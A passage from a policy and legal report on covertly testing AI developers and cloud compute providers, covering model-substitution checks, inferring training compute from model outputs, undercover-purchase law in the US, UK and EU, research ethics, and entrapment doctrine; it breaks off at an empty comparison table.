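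*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the spread of answers to each question and combines the results into a single verdict. It can also identify the substitute, but only from a list of models the tester has already examined. A developer's secret model wouldn't be on that list, so the tester could detect the switch without identifying the new model.

These tests all came from work on the relay problem, and none of the four papers reports using them to compare an evaluator's copy with the version a developer sells to the public. A tester making this comparison should question both versions within the same few hours, because developers update their models. She should also compare two of her anonymous accounts. If those two match but the evaluators' copy differs from both, the developer should explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as one version being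 compressed to make it cheaper to run.

If all the copies match, the developer is probably not switching models, but it could still have lied to evaluators about how it trained the model. KBF might also fail to detect extra training given only to the public version, for example in programming, if that training hardly affected the model's memory of obscure facts.

### What can a model's answers reveal about its training?

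Scher suggests that inspectors look for "unexplained capability gains". If an agreement limits both compute and research, models should stop improving, so a large improvement suggests that somebody is breaking one of the limits. He ranks this idea eleventh of 12 for monitoring declared organisations. Nobody can predict a model's capabilities well from the resources that went into it, so he thinks a surprising result could justify only further investigation.

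Inspectors need some idea of what a developer could have achieved within the rules before they can call a gain unexplained. MIRI's post discusses one possible source, a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret project might have. It would be meant to show how far cheats could have got, but inspectors could run a similar project within the limits for comparison. The post is ambivalent about the shadow project because it would itself do the research that the agreement was meant to stop.

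Inspectors could badly misjudge the size of a training run if they inferred it from the model's ability. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates an evader who trains a model at 4,706 small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. By the paper's formulas, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the model would be only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ in a single data centre. Much of the computation is wasted because the sites can't exchange results often enough, and because their limited memory forces the evader to train too small a model on too much data. An inspector judging by ability would underestimate the computation by a factor of 12. If the developer had better algorithms than the inspector assumed, the inspector could overestimate it instead.

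A model's answers may also give a clue to its size. Fang and colleagues describe a related method, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, that estimates a model's capacity from how many facts it can recall. Suppose such a test correctly showed that a model had 400 billion parameters, all used for every token. By the 6 × N × D estimate, training it on 2 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on 15 trillion would take 3.6 × 10²⁵. The EU's notification threshold lies between the two, so a tester who knew only the number of parameters couldn't tell whether the training had crossed it.

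The same method also looks for wrong answers that two models share. These can be a sign of copying, because a model trained on the answers of another firm's model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the older model gets 100 obscure questions wrong, and unrelated models usually repeat about five of those errors. A new model that repeated 30 would look suspicious. However, both models might have learned the errors from the same faulty web page, or the new one might have been trained on web pages where users had posted the older one's answers.

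Even clear evidence of copying wouldn't show how much compute the developer used. Copying may well breach the other firm's terms of service, but it can save compute because the developer gets worked answers it would otherwise have had to produce. Copying could therefore explain a sudden gain in ability without a large secret training run.

A model's answers also don't reveal which chips trained it. The Wire China mentions a Reuters report, based on the account of an anonymous senior American official, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls keep from China. Questioning the model wouldn't settle the matter, because the same training on permitted chips would have produced much the same model. A tester would need shipping records, somebody who had worked on the project, or access to the data centre.

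None of these methods works on a model that nobody outside the developer can use. A company might keep its strongest model for its own research, and a government might keep one for its armed forces. Scher acknowledges that capability tests are useless when development is entirely secret, although an agreement could give inspectors access to declared models before release. Anonymous buyers have to wait until release, and by then the developer has finished most or all of the training.

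## What do law and research ethics allow a covert tester to do?

A covert tester lies to a company about who she is or what she wants, and how the law treats that lie depends on whom she works for. Police officers and some regulators have an express power to pose as customers. Researchers and journalists have no such power, but they may do anything the law doesn't forbid, and U.S. law doesn't forbid many false statements to salespeople.

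### Police officers

American police don't need a warrant to pose as a customer. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed an undercover agent to enter a home to buy drugs because the seller had invited him in. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), it held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had neither searched the shop nor seized anything. An agent who rents chips offered to the public is in much the same position.

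The main limits on the FBI are internal rules, which a defendant can't enforce in court. Under the Attorney General's guidelines on undercover operations, a committee at headquarters reviews sensitive cases, such as those involving foreign governments, political organisations or the news media. An agent may propose a crime only if there is some indication that the target has done or is likely to do something similar, or if the offer is set up to attract people already inclined to accept it. Making false job offers to AI researchers chosen at random would probably break these guidelines.

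Britain regulates undercover work by statute, through the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. An officer who forms a relationship with someone to gather information covertly needs authorisation from a senior officer, who must find the operation necessary and proportionate. If the operation lasts more than a year, an independent judicial commissioner must also approve it.

A quick purchase may not need this authorisation. The government's code of practice gives the example of officials sending a teenager into a shop to buy alcohol, where any relationship with the shopkeeper is very slight. By that reasoning, an officer could probably rent eight chips through a website without authorisation, but would need it to negotiate with a sales team for several weeks.

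Since 2021, British authorities have been able to authorise an undercover source to commit a crime. If a country banned AI training above a set limit, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes, a tester's run above that limit would itself be illegal. The country would need a similar exemption for its testers, or would have to keep their runs below the limit.

### Regulators in the EU

EU law expressly allows some regulators to buy things under a false name. Regulation 2019/1020 (European Union, 2019) requires member states to let their market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules, "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity". The authorities may inspect and reverse-engineer the samples. A country can let an authority decide when to use this power or require it to ask a court first. Either way, its use must be proportionate to the harm. The authority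 must also normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before ordering it to do anything.

Consumer law provides a second power. Article 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), which governs cooperation between national consumer authorities, lists the powers those authorities must have. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include test purchases of goods and services, under a cover identity "where necessary". Countries can interpret that condition differently. Hannes Snellman's *Broader powers for consumer authorities*, a law firm's comparison of the Finnish and Swedish proposals for implementing the regulation, found that Finland's was somewhat stricter. It would let the Finnish authority hide its identity only if the seller would otherwise discover the test.

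Neither power fits a company that rents out AI chips. Regulation 2019/1020 covers only manufactured products subject to a list of EU laws, and renting out chips is a service. The consumer regulation does cover services, but a start-up that wants 1,000 chips is not a consumer.

Even where the power applies, paying under a false name can be difficult. In *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance to the European Commission, the minister complained that Dutch authorities could not use this power online in practice. EU rules against money laundering require payment companies to send correct information about the payer with each transfer, so the seller could see that its customer was a regulator. The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and hired buyers, but did not think any would solve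 the problem permanently. Commission officials had suggested giving investigators fake passports or identity cards, but the ministry considered this disproportionate and impractical, and asked for a change in the law.

In its reply, *Letter from Ministry of Finance, Netherlands re the power of authorities* (2024), the European Commission maintained that the money-laundering rules do not prevent test purchases under a cover identity. It did not promise an exemption, but noted that a report on the payment rules was due by June 2027 and an evaluation of Regulation 2019/1020 was due in 2026. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), expected the Commission to propose revising that regulation around September 2026.

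The payment problem would be worse for anyone testing cloud providers. A toy shop has little reason to check who paid, but a provider with a good KYC process will. If a regulator's own name appears on the bank transfer, careful providers could recognize the test, and it would work only on careless ones.

### Does the AI Act extend these powers to models or their training?

Article 74 of the AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems by treating them as products. It also lets authorities use the regulation's power to use a cover identity remotely. A chatbot is an AI system, so a national authority could open an account under a false name and test the chatbot as an ordinary user.

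The model behind the chatbot comes under different rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations and kept them separate from those for AI systems. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office.

When the AI Office uses its main powers over models, the developer knows who is asking, so these powers can't replace an anonymous purchase. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, but it must give its reasons when it requests access. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is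 higher.

Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, offers one partial way round this. It gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office could probably buy a ChatGPT account under a cover identity to check that the system complied with the Act. It is less clear whether it could do so to look for an undeclared training run, because the duty to notify concerns the model rather than the system.

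None of these provisions lets an authority covertly test the training process. Authorities can use a power to acquire samples only once there is a product, and a training run doesn't produce one until it has finished. The AI Act also exempts most research and development before a system or model reaches the market, although the duty to notify the Commission of very large runs still applies. An EU authority would need a new power or help from the police to covertly place a training run with a cloud provider.

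The European Commission has asked for its own power to make test purchases in consumer law investigations. The National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* (2026) reports that a proposal of 11 November would let the Commission investigate large companies whose breaches affect at least two-thirds of member states, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, which would not cover a business renting chips from another business.

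### Public auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has no police powers and can't punish anyone. By law it evaluates federal programmes, often at the request of a congressional committee. The chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security requested its 2022 test of the trade in radioactive material. Formally, GAO was testing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's controls, and it dealt with sellers only for that purpose. It followed investigation standards set by a council of federal inspectors general, and used only information and technology available to the public.

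GAO could use the same authority to test how well BIS enforces its November 2026 rule on remote access. It would have a weaker case for testing whether American cloud providers identify their domestic customers, because no federal programme requires them to.

A university should not assume it can copy GAO's methods, because a private researcher who forged a federal licence, as GAO's investigators did, could face prosecution.

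### Researchers and journalists

The first legal risk for a private tester is breach of contract, because registering under an invented name often breaks a provider's terms of service. Amazon's cloud terms, quoted in Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), forbid "any illegal or fraudulent activity" and reserve the right to investigate suspected violations. Amazon could close the tester's account or sue her, though it would have trouble showing much of a loss if she had paid her bill.

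American researchers used to worry that breaking a website's terms was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Two court cases have greatly reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake job seekers and fake vacancies on hiring websites to look for discrimination. A federal district court concluded that doing so would not be a crime under the Act, even though it broke the sites' terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to access the database even though he misused it.

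The Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone, without a password or other technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against the sites' terms. A tester who opens an ordinary account and uses only the features available to it therefore seems fairly safe in the United States. She would lose that protection by borrowing someone's password or looking at another customer's files, and she can't rely on American cases when she tests a provider in another country.

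**Fraud.** A lie is not fraud unless the liar is trying to obtain money or property. A tester who withdraws before signing a contract obtains neither, which is a good legal reason to stop early. If she rents the chips, paying in full does not rule out fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to obtain a deal can be guilty of wire fraud even without meaning to cause the other side a financial loss. That case concerned contractors who wanted money, and a prosecutor might have little interest in a researcher who paid full price for computing she didn't want. A planted run still carries more risk than an abandoned application, because the tester uses the service after lying about why she wanted it.

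A journalist could take a job in a provider's sales department to see how it treats questionable customers. Two reporters for the American broadcaster ABC did something similar at the supermarket chain Food Lion, where they got jobs with false résumés and secretly filmed how the stores handled food. A jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million, nearly all of it punitive damages for fraud. In 1999 a federal appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and left the company with two dollars in damages, one for trespass and one for the reporters' disloyalty as employees. The court also refused to make ABC pay for the harm done by the broadcast, because Food Lion had not tried to prove defamation.

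Posing as a customer is legally safer than going undercover as an employee, because only an employee owes the company loyalty. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), another appeals court found no trespass when people with hidden cameras posed as patients at an eye clinic. The court compared them to testers who pose as home buyers to uncover racial discrimination.

Recording a sales call can be a separate offence. Federal law allows it if one person on the call agrees, and the tester can be that person. California, where many technology companies are based, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A tester who calls a Californian provider should take written notes instead.

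### Can a tester break export law by completing the purchase?

A tester checking the November 2026 rule needs a customer that appears to have a Chinese parent company. If the parent is invented and the real owner is an American university, no Chinese company gets access to anything. A real Chinese-owned company would be far more convincing, since it could supply genuine documents, but recruiting one could cause the very breach the test was meant to detect. If a Malaysian data centre switched on 1,000 H200 chips for that company, it would have access to about 15.8 million TPP, well above the limit of 12 million.

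Submitting false paperwork can be an offence even if the tester never uses any chips. American export regulations forbid false statements to BIS in connection with an export document, whether made directly or through someone else. Under the November rule, the chip supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, so a shareholder invented by a tester could end up in a file the supplier sends to BIS. The regulations also forbid soliciting a violation. A tester can argue that she never intended a violation to occur, but it would be better not to need that defence.

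GAO avoided a similar problem by refusing each radioactive source on delivery, but renting compute involves no physical delivery that a tester could refuse. She has to make sure that her account can't start the chips, or that the account's real owner may lawfully use them. She should also sign nothing addressed to the government and tell BIS about the test in advance. A government agency can settle this with BIS directly, but a private researcher may get no answer, which would not count as permission.

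### Testing in another country

Many of the providers worth testing are outside the United States, where a tester's powers generally don't apply. International law bars police from investigating on another country's territory without its consent. It is less clear whether an officer breaks this rule by emailing a foreign sales team from her own desk. Some countries also have specific offences, such as the Swiss crime of carrying out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission.

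A private tester can get into trouble for asking who owns a company. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its Chinese employees. The authorities fined the firm about $1.5 million for doing survey work without approval, and released the last of the employees in 2025. China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. A local assistant who investigated whether a Chinese data centre was training a banned model would be at much greater risk than the researcher abroad who hired her.

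A covert test can easily extend to other countries. In an abandoned test of American customs checks, GAO approached sellers in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America and received offers from companies in China and Hungary.

The safest arrangement is for the host country to agree to the test. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean police, and the two governments could also run a test purchase jointly. However, an official might warn the data centre, particularly if the state owns it.

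An international agreement could address part of this problem. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This would limit both the freedom of foreign inspectors and the host's ability to protect its own companies. The same judge could approve stings, though Scher does not propose this. Governments would still have to let foreign agents lie to their citizens, which they may find harder to accept than open inspections.

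### What may the US government learn about a provider's customers?

A covert purchase in the United States raises few constitutional problems, because the seller chooses to deal with the tester. Harder problems arise when the government wants information about other customers. For instance, if a provider fails to detect a planted training run, an investigator may want the provider's records of every similar job. Those customers could object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, and the provider could object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

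Lu examines both objections in a student article for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Her argument depends on what the government asks for.

| Information the government wants | Is it a search of the customer? | Is it compelled speech by the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP address | Probably not | Probably permitted |
| Chips used, time and length of a run | Probably not | Probably permitted |
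| A judgement on whether a model could be used maliciously | Depends on what the provider has to inspect | Courts may apply a stricter test |
| Encrypted code or training data | Probably, if the government compels it | Forcing a provider to build a way in is probably unconstitutional |

The first two rows rest on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that a telephone customer has no right to privacy in the numbers he dials, because he gives them to the phone company. By the same reasoning, a cloud customer has no right to privacy in its name and hours of use, which it gives to the provider. The customer has a stronger claim to privacy in the content of its work, and encryption strengthens that claim further. No court has settled how far the claim protects data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, since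 it resembles translating a text into another language.

Chip telemetry is harder to classify. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses contain none of the customer's code, but the classifier is designed to infer what the customer is doing. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from outside with a thermal imager. Lu notes that the decision depended mainly on the home's special protection. A data centre doesn't have that protection, so the government would probably have a stronger case there.

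**When does a provider become a government agent?** The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider such as Amazon can look for misuse of its own machines and report what it finds without a warrant. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court therefore held that Google was acting for itself when it scanned its customers' files.

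Lu concludes that the draft cloud rule of 2024 would have passed this test, because providers would have had to report only the foreign training runs they knew about. A duty to search for hidden runs would be riskier. She found no public evidence that the leading providers examine what models their customers train, so they would find it hard to claim that they had always wanted to do so for business reasons.

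Her argument raises a problem for planted runs. If a regulator planted runs with providers and fined those that failed to notice, providers would start looking for hidden training to avoid the fines, and a customer caught this way could argue that the government had made the provider search. A test purchase is less likely to have this effect, because a provider can check a new customer's identity without looking inside anyone's work.

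Without a warrant, the government may look only at what a private company has already found. Two federal appeals courts have held that investigators needed a warrant to open a file that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it without one. If a provider passed on raw flags from a classifier, the resulting evidence could therefore be lawful in one part of the country but not in another. Having an analyst review each flag first would reduce this risk but add to the backlog.

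Providers could try to solve the problem by getting customers to consent in the terms of service, but courts disagree about whether this works. One judge accepted that a Microsoft customer had given up his privacy by agreeing to the company's terms, while another court thought a provider's right to look at emails did not normally let the government read them. Lu found that none of the three largest cloud providers explicitly stated in their terms that they would monitor customers' content for the police.

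Under compelled-speech law, the government can usually make a company disclose plain facts, such as the length of a training run, if this isn't too burdensome. An opinion about whether a model is dangerous doesn't count as a plain fact. Lu argues that ordering a provider to break its own encryption would raise an even more serious speech problem, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the provider would have to write code that contradicted its promises to customers. This is the least certain part of her argument. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a murderer's iPhone, but the court never ruled on it because the FBI got into the phone another way.

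Lu recommends that the government ask only for usage figures and transaction records, and accepts that the government would then learn less. A planted run tests whether the provider can infer more than this data shows, so it tests the kind of monitoring that is most open to challenge.

### Deceiving staff and wasting their time

A test can be legal and still treat people badly. A salesperson who answers a false enquiry hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and she may lose her job if the company learns that she approved a customer she should have refused.

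Research ethics allows deception under certain conditions. American rules for federally funded research on people let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers should also debrief participants afterwards where appropriate. A test purchase can meet these conditions, since a provider that knew about it would behave differently. The tester should leave employees' names out of her results and report on the company's procedures. She can ask the company not to punish anyone, though it may refuse.

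Ethics boards may not examine such a test closely, because they can classify it as research on organisations. In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. Princeton's board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. Some recipients ran small personal sites, took the emails for legal threats and worried about the cost of a lawyer. The researchers apologised and stopped the study. In the same year, the maintainers of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had deliberately submitted flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. Minnesota's board had also decided that the work did not involve human subjects.

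A tester of cloud providers should ask for a full ethics review even if the rules don't require one, and the review should include someone who has worked in a provider's sales or compliance team. That person would know things like whether a large enquiry makes a company set chips aside. If a provider reserved 1,000 chips for a week for a customer who did not exist, it could lose $336,000 in rent at two dollars per chip-hour. The tester can avoid most of this cost by asking for a start date months away, withdrawing promptly, and never letting a provider turn away a real customer to hold chips for her.

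Regulators have less reason to worry about the cost of testing, because EU countries may let their authorities recover it from a company that has broken the rules. But an honest company that spends two days on a false application isn't compensated, so a regulator that tests often should consider paying for that time.

A careful provider may also report the tester, as happened to GAO. The tester can avoid a needless investigation by giving an authority a list of her invented companies before she starts, much as the MIT team obtained the FBI's approval for its DNA orders. If a report arrives, an official can check the list before sending anyone to investigate. The list should go to as few people as possible, and not to an office that regularly deals with providers.

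A planted run produces a model, so the tester should also keep that model small and have someone else confirm that she has deleted it. If a test would require a model that could do harm, she should simulate the run instead.

### Should a tester name the providers that fail?

Customers and regulators would like to know which providers have weak checks, but naming a provider before it fixes them also helps smugglers and prohibited customers find it. Naming a provider may also be unfair if the result rests on a single application.

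GAO did not name the sellers that accepted its forgeries. It published a shortened report and put the sensitive details in a restricted version. The NRC, whose controls had failed, decided which information was sensitive and so influenced what the public could read. An independent reviewer would be a better judge of what to withhold.

The tester can tell each provider privately, give it a fixed period to fix the problem, and then publish. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a software flaw. The tester should eventually publish even if the provider does nothing. When she names a company, she should describe only what happened, for instance that the company approved an application with no named owner on a certain date. Such a statement is fairer than calling the company a haven for smugglers, and easier to defend against a defamation claim.

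### Do foreign customer profiles encourage discrimination?

American export rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on the ethnicity of the person signing up. A careless tester could confuse the two by giving the suspicious customer a Chinese name and the innocent customer an English one. Providers would then pass the test by turning away people with Chinese names, including American citizens. US civil rights law forbids companies to refuse a contract because of someone's race, which courts have read to include ancestry.

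The tester should therefore keep the same contact person and change only the company's ownership. She can also add a customer whose founder has a Chinese name but whose company is wholly American. A provider that asks about the Chinese parent company and accepts the wholly American company is following the rule. If the provider rejects both customers, the tester should report that as a different kind of failure.

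If tests become routine, the easiest way for a provider to pass them all would be to refuse all customers from certain countries, including the many whom the law allows it to serve. Testers could reduce the incentive to do this by scoring wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

### Could governments use covert tests for political repression?

British history shows that Scher's worry that governments might turn such methods on their political opponents is realistic. From 1968, a secret unit of London's police infiltrated hundreds of political groups, many of them peaceful. Officers from that unit and a later one deceived several women into long relationships. In 2021 a tribunal ruled that the police had violated the rights of one of these women, Kate Wilson, including her freedoms of expression and assembly. Senior officers had authorised the undercover work under the 2000 Act, so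 internal approval did not prevent the abuse.

Test purchases carry less of this risk than stings. A regulator that sends the same application to every large provider learns about their procedures but little about anyone's politics. To make a false job offer, the government must choose a person, study her and win her confidence, and in doing so it will learn much more than whether she is willing to break a rule on AI training.

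An authority could limit the danger by using false recruitment only against people it already has specific grounds to suspect, and only with approval from a judge independent of the investigators. It could also delete what it learns about people who refuse, and publish the number of approaches each year so that a parliament could notice a sudden rise. None of this would restrain a government that controls its own judges. Scher's idea of an international judge might help in that case, but only for tests run under the agreement, because such a government could still run its own stings and present them as AI safety tests.

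## How can the evidence from a covert test be used?

If a provider fails a covert test, that shows a control did not work on one occasion, not that the provider hosts illicit training. Suppose a tester posing as a Singaporean software company asks to rent 1,000 H200 chips from a Malaysian data centre for 90 days and leaves the owner's name off the application. A salesman replies that they can sort that out later and sends a contract with a start date. The tester then withdraws. She can prove that he offered the chips to a company without knowing who owned it, but not that a real customer has got in the same way, or that nobody would have stopped the order before the company could use the chips.

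The failure should still make an investigator somewhat more suspicious. Take the failure rates assumed earlier, 60% for providers that host illicit training and 15% for the others, and suppose that 2% of all providers host it. The probability that a provider which failed is hosting illicit training is then:

0.02 × 0.60 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.15) ≈ 0.08

Even if those rates are right, an investigator who accused every provider that failed would be wrong about 12 times in 13.

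### From a private letter to a prosecution

The easiest way to use the Malaysian result is to send it to the data centre. Its managers need only enough detail to find the application and work out why nobody stopped it, and the tester doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. But the managers might blame the salesman and change nothing, so the tester should repeat the test later.

A regulator could also treat the result as a reason for an audit. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them, but don't have to show the probable cause required for a criminal search. They can rely on evidence of a particular violation or on a neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect. A rule of auditing every provider that fails a test might qualify as such a plan. American officials can't get a warrant for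 a building in Malaysia, but they could question the chip supplier, which has to find out how the data centre checks its customers.

The regulator can impose a fine only if there has been a breach, and a test doesn't by itself produce one. The November 2026 export rule concerns access by companies with headquarters in China and certain other places, and the tester's company isn't one of them. American tobacco enforcement avoids this problem. Food and Drug Administration inspectors take people under the legal age into shops to buy cigarettes, so the sale itself breaks the law. The agency normally sends the shop a warning letter the first time and seeks fines for later violations. A legislature could make test purchases of computing work similarly by forbidding providers to accept any customer whose owner they haven't identified. The provider would then be in breach even if the customer turned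 out to be harmless.

Under the present rule, the regulator would have to find a real customer. Suppose an audit finds that the same salesman rented 1,000 chips for 90 days, on the same terms, to a company with a parent in Shenzhen. The maximum civil penalty under American export law is the greater of a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars and twice the value of the transaction. At two dollars per chip-hour, the contract would be worth $4.3 million. If that counted as the value of the transaction, the maximum would be about $8.6 million. To impose a penalty, the regulator would have to show that a breach was more likely than not.

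A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant wilfully broke the export rules. A salesman who put off a question about ownership probably didn't break them wilfully. The test purchase can't show what he would have done if he had known the answer, because the tester deliberately kept it from him. Investigators would therefore need a sting in which an agent says plainly that the parent company is in Shenzhen and has no licence. It wouldn't matter much that the company was invented, since American courts can convict someone of attempting a crime that the facts made impossible. A conspiracy charge would be harder, because an agreement with only an undercover agent doesn't count as a conspiracy.

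### Keeping a record that others will believe

The tested company may say that the tester left out results that favored it. She can answer this if she fixed the plan in advance and logged every attempt, including those the company passed. If a provider wrongly accepts 20% of doubtful applications, a tester who applies five times has about a 67% chance of being accepted at least once. Reporting only the acceptances would make the provider look less careful than it is.

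A tester should record conversations where the law allows it, and keep notes in case the recording fails. Both proved necessary in *R. v Ali Syed* (2018), a terrorism case that reached the Court of Appeal. Officers of the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had posed online as a contact who could help a London teenager obtain weapons. One of them met him in a café for 40 minutes, but only 40 seconds were recorded. The prosecution could still rely on a schedule of 876 online messages and entries, a recording of a second meeting, and his application for a bank loan, apparently to pay for a bomb.

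The loan application was useful because the officers hadn't produced it. He claimed that he had applied for the loan only to make his role-playing more convincing, but he couldn't claim that the officers had invented the application. The equivalent in a test of a data centre might be an invoice or an entry in the data centre's own sales system. When the tester discloses the test, she should ask the company to preserve its records so that others can compare them with hers.

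The same judgment lists authentication of the evidence as one of five factors that matter when a defendant alleges entrapment. The others are whether the police had reasonable suspicion, who authorised and supervised them, whether their methods were necessary and proportionate, and whether they caused the crime or only offered an ordinary opportunity to commit it.

Since 2017, American federal courts have accepted hashes as a way to authenticate a copy of a file, if a qualified person certifies the process. But a hash can't show that the file was genuine to begin with. If the tester altered an email on Monday and hashed it on Tuesday, the hash would match the altered version. She should therefore send the hashes to an outside custodian on the day she collects the files.

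Emails are often better protected against forgery, because many mail servers attach a cryptographic signature, called DKIM, to each outgoing message. An expert can use the signature to check that the message came through a server authorised by the company's domain and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The tester should save the original message and the server's public key, because a screenshot doesn't include the signature and the company may later stop publishing the key.

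The custodian of the evidence should have no stake in the result. It keeps the originals and a list of everyone who has handled them, while the tester works from copies. In an American court, a gap in that list usually makes the evidence less persuasive but doesn't exclude it. For instance, if a laptop sat in an unlocked office for a weekend, the defence can tell the jury that someone else might have used it.

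The company also needs a chance to reply before a regulator imposes a penalty. The Malaysian data centre might show that its compliance team had already blocked the order, which the tester couldn't have seen. She would then have to change her conclusion, though not her account of what the salesman wrote.

### When does an offer become entrapment?

Entrapment is seldom an issue when a false application is followed by a private letter, but it becomes important when the state wants to punish someone for accepting an offer that its own agent made.

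**United States.** When a defendant claims entrapment, federal courts ask whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. The US Supreme Court first recognised the defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a Prohibition-era case. An agent posing as a tourist visited a factory worker in North Carolina and told him, truthfully, that they had served in the same army division. The agent asked for whisky at least three times before the man left and returned with half a gallon. The court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider entrapment. Officers may use tricks and offer someone the opportunity to commit a crime, but they may not lure an otherwise innocent person into one.

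In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had supplied drugs to an informer. The two had met at a doctor's office, where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informer said that his treatment wasn't working and kept asking for drugs until the man gave in. Prosecutors pointed to the man's two earlier drug convictions, but these were five and nine years old, and a search of his flat had found no drugs.

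The court also criticised the agent in charge for never asking how the informer had made contact. It said the government couldn't use an informer and then plead ignorance of his methods. An investigator who sends a broker to sound out chip owners therefore needs a log that starts with the broker's first call.

In the US Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months, using five invented organisations and a fake pen pal, before he ordered child pornography from one of them. The court held that once the government has induced a crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before agents first approached him. The prosecutors' only evidence from before that contact was an order for magazines that were legal at the time, which wasn't enough. The court added that he would probably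 have had no entrapment defence to put to a jury if he had promptly accepted a single offer.

Chip cases could easily run into the same difficulty, because cloud companies relied for years on official advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules. Serving Chinese customers in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a data centre's owner was disposed to break the 2026 rule. Evidence of illegal business that didn't depend on the agent would be much stronger. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), the US Supreme Court let a conviction stand partly because the defendant had been making the drug before and after the agent's visits.

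Juries usually decide whether there was entrapment, according to the US Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases*. A defendant may deny the crime and claim entrapment in the same trial.

English law has no entrapment defence, but a judge can stop a prosecution if the authorities behaved so badly that a trial would bring the justice system into disrepute. In the House of Lords' leading judgment, *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Nicholls asked whether the police had done no more than present an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. He gave the example of plain-clothes officers who bought cans of lager from a shopkeeper whose licence didn't allow him to sell them singly. He contrasted this with an officer who badgers an addict for drugs and keeps offering more money until the addict supplies them.

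Another of his examples was *Nottingham City Council v Amin*, in which officers hailed a taxi outside its licensed area. The court saw nothing wrong with offering an opportunity that the driver freely took and would have taken from anyone else.

The House of Lords decided two drug cases together in *Looseley*. In one, an officer contacted the defendant, agreed a price and bought heroin from him three times, as the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* recounts, and the Lords allowed the prosecution to go ahead. In the other, officers first won the defendant over by selling him cheap contraband cigarettes and then pressed him for heroin, and the Lords agreed with the trial judge's decision to stop the case.

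English police normally need some grounds for suspicion before running a covert test, though they can suspect a place rather than a particular person. Lord Nicholls accepted that random testing may sometimes be the only practicable way to police a trade. That would help a regulator that sends the same application to every large cloud provider, but it is unlikely to justify making false job offers to researchers chosen at random.

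The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a country gave someone a fair trial, not whether he is guilty. Its main judgment on entrapment, *Case of Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), concerned two police officers who had asked a man to get them heroin. No judge had supervised the operation, the authorities had no good reason to suspect him of dealing, and he had no more drugs on him than the officers had requested. The court concluded that the officers had incited the crime instead of investigating him in an "essentially passive manner", and that his trial was therefore unfair.

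Lord Hoffmann warned in *Looseley* against reading "passive" too literally. In his view, an officer in an authorised operation may still take an active step such as offering to buy something illegal.

| | US federal courts | England | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
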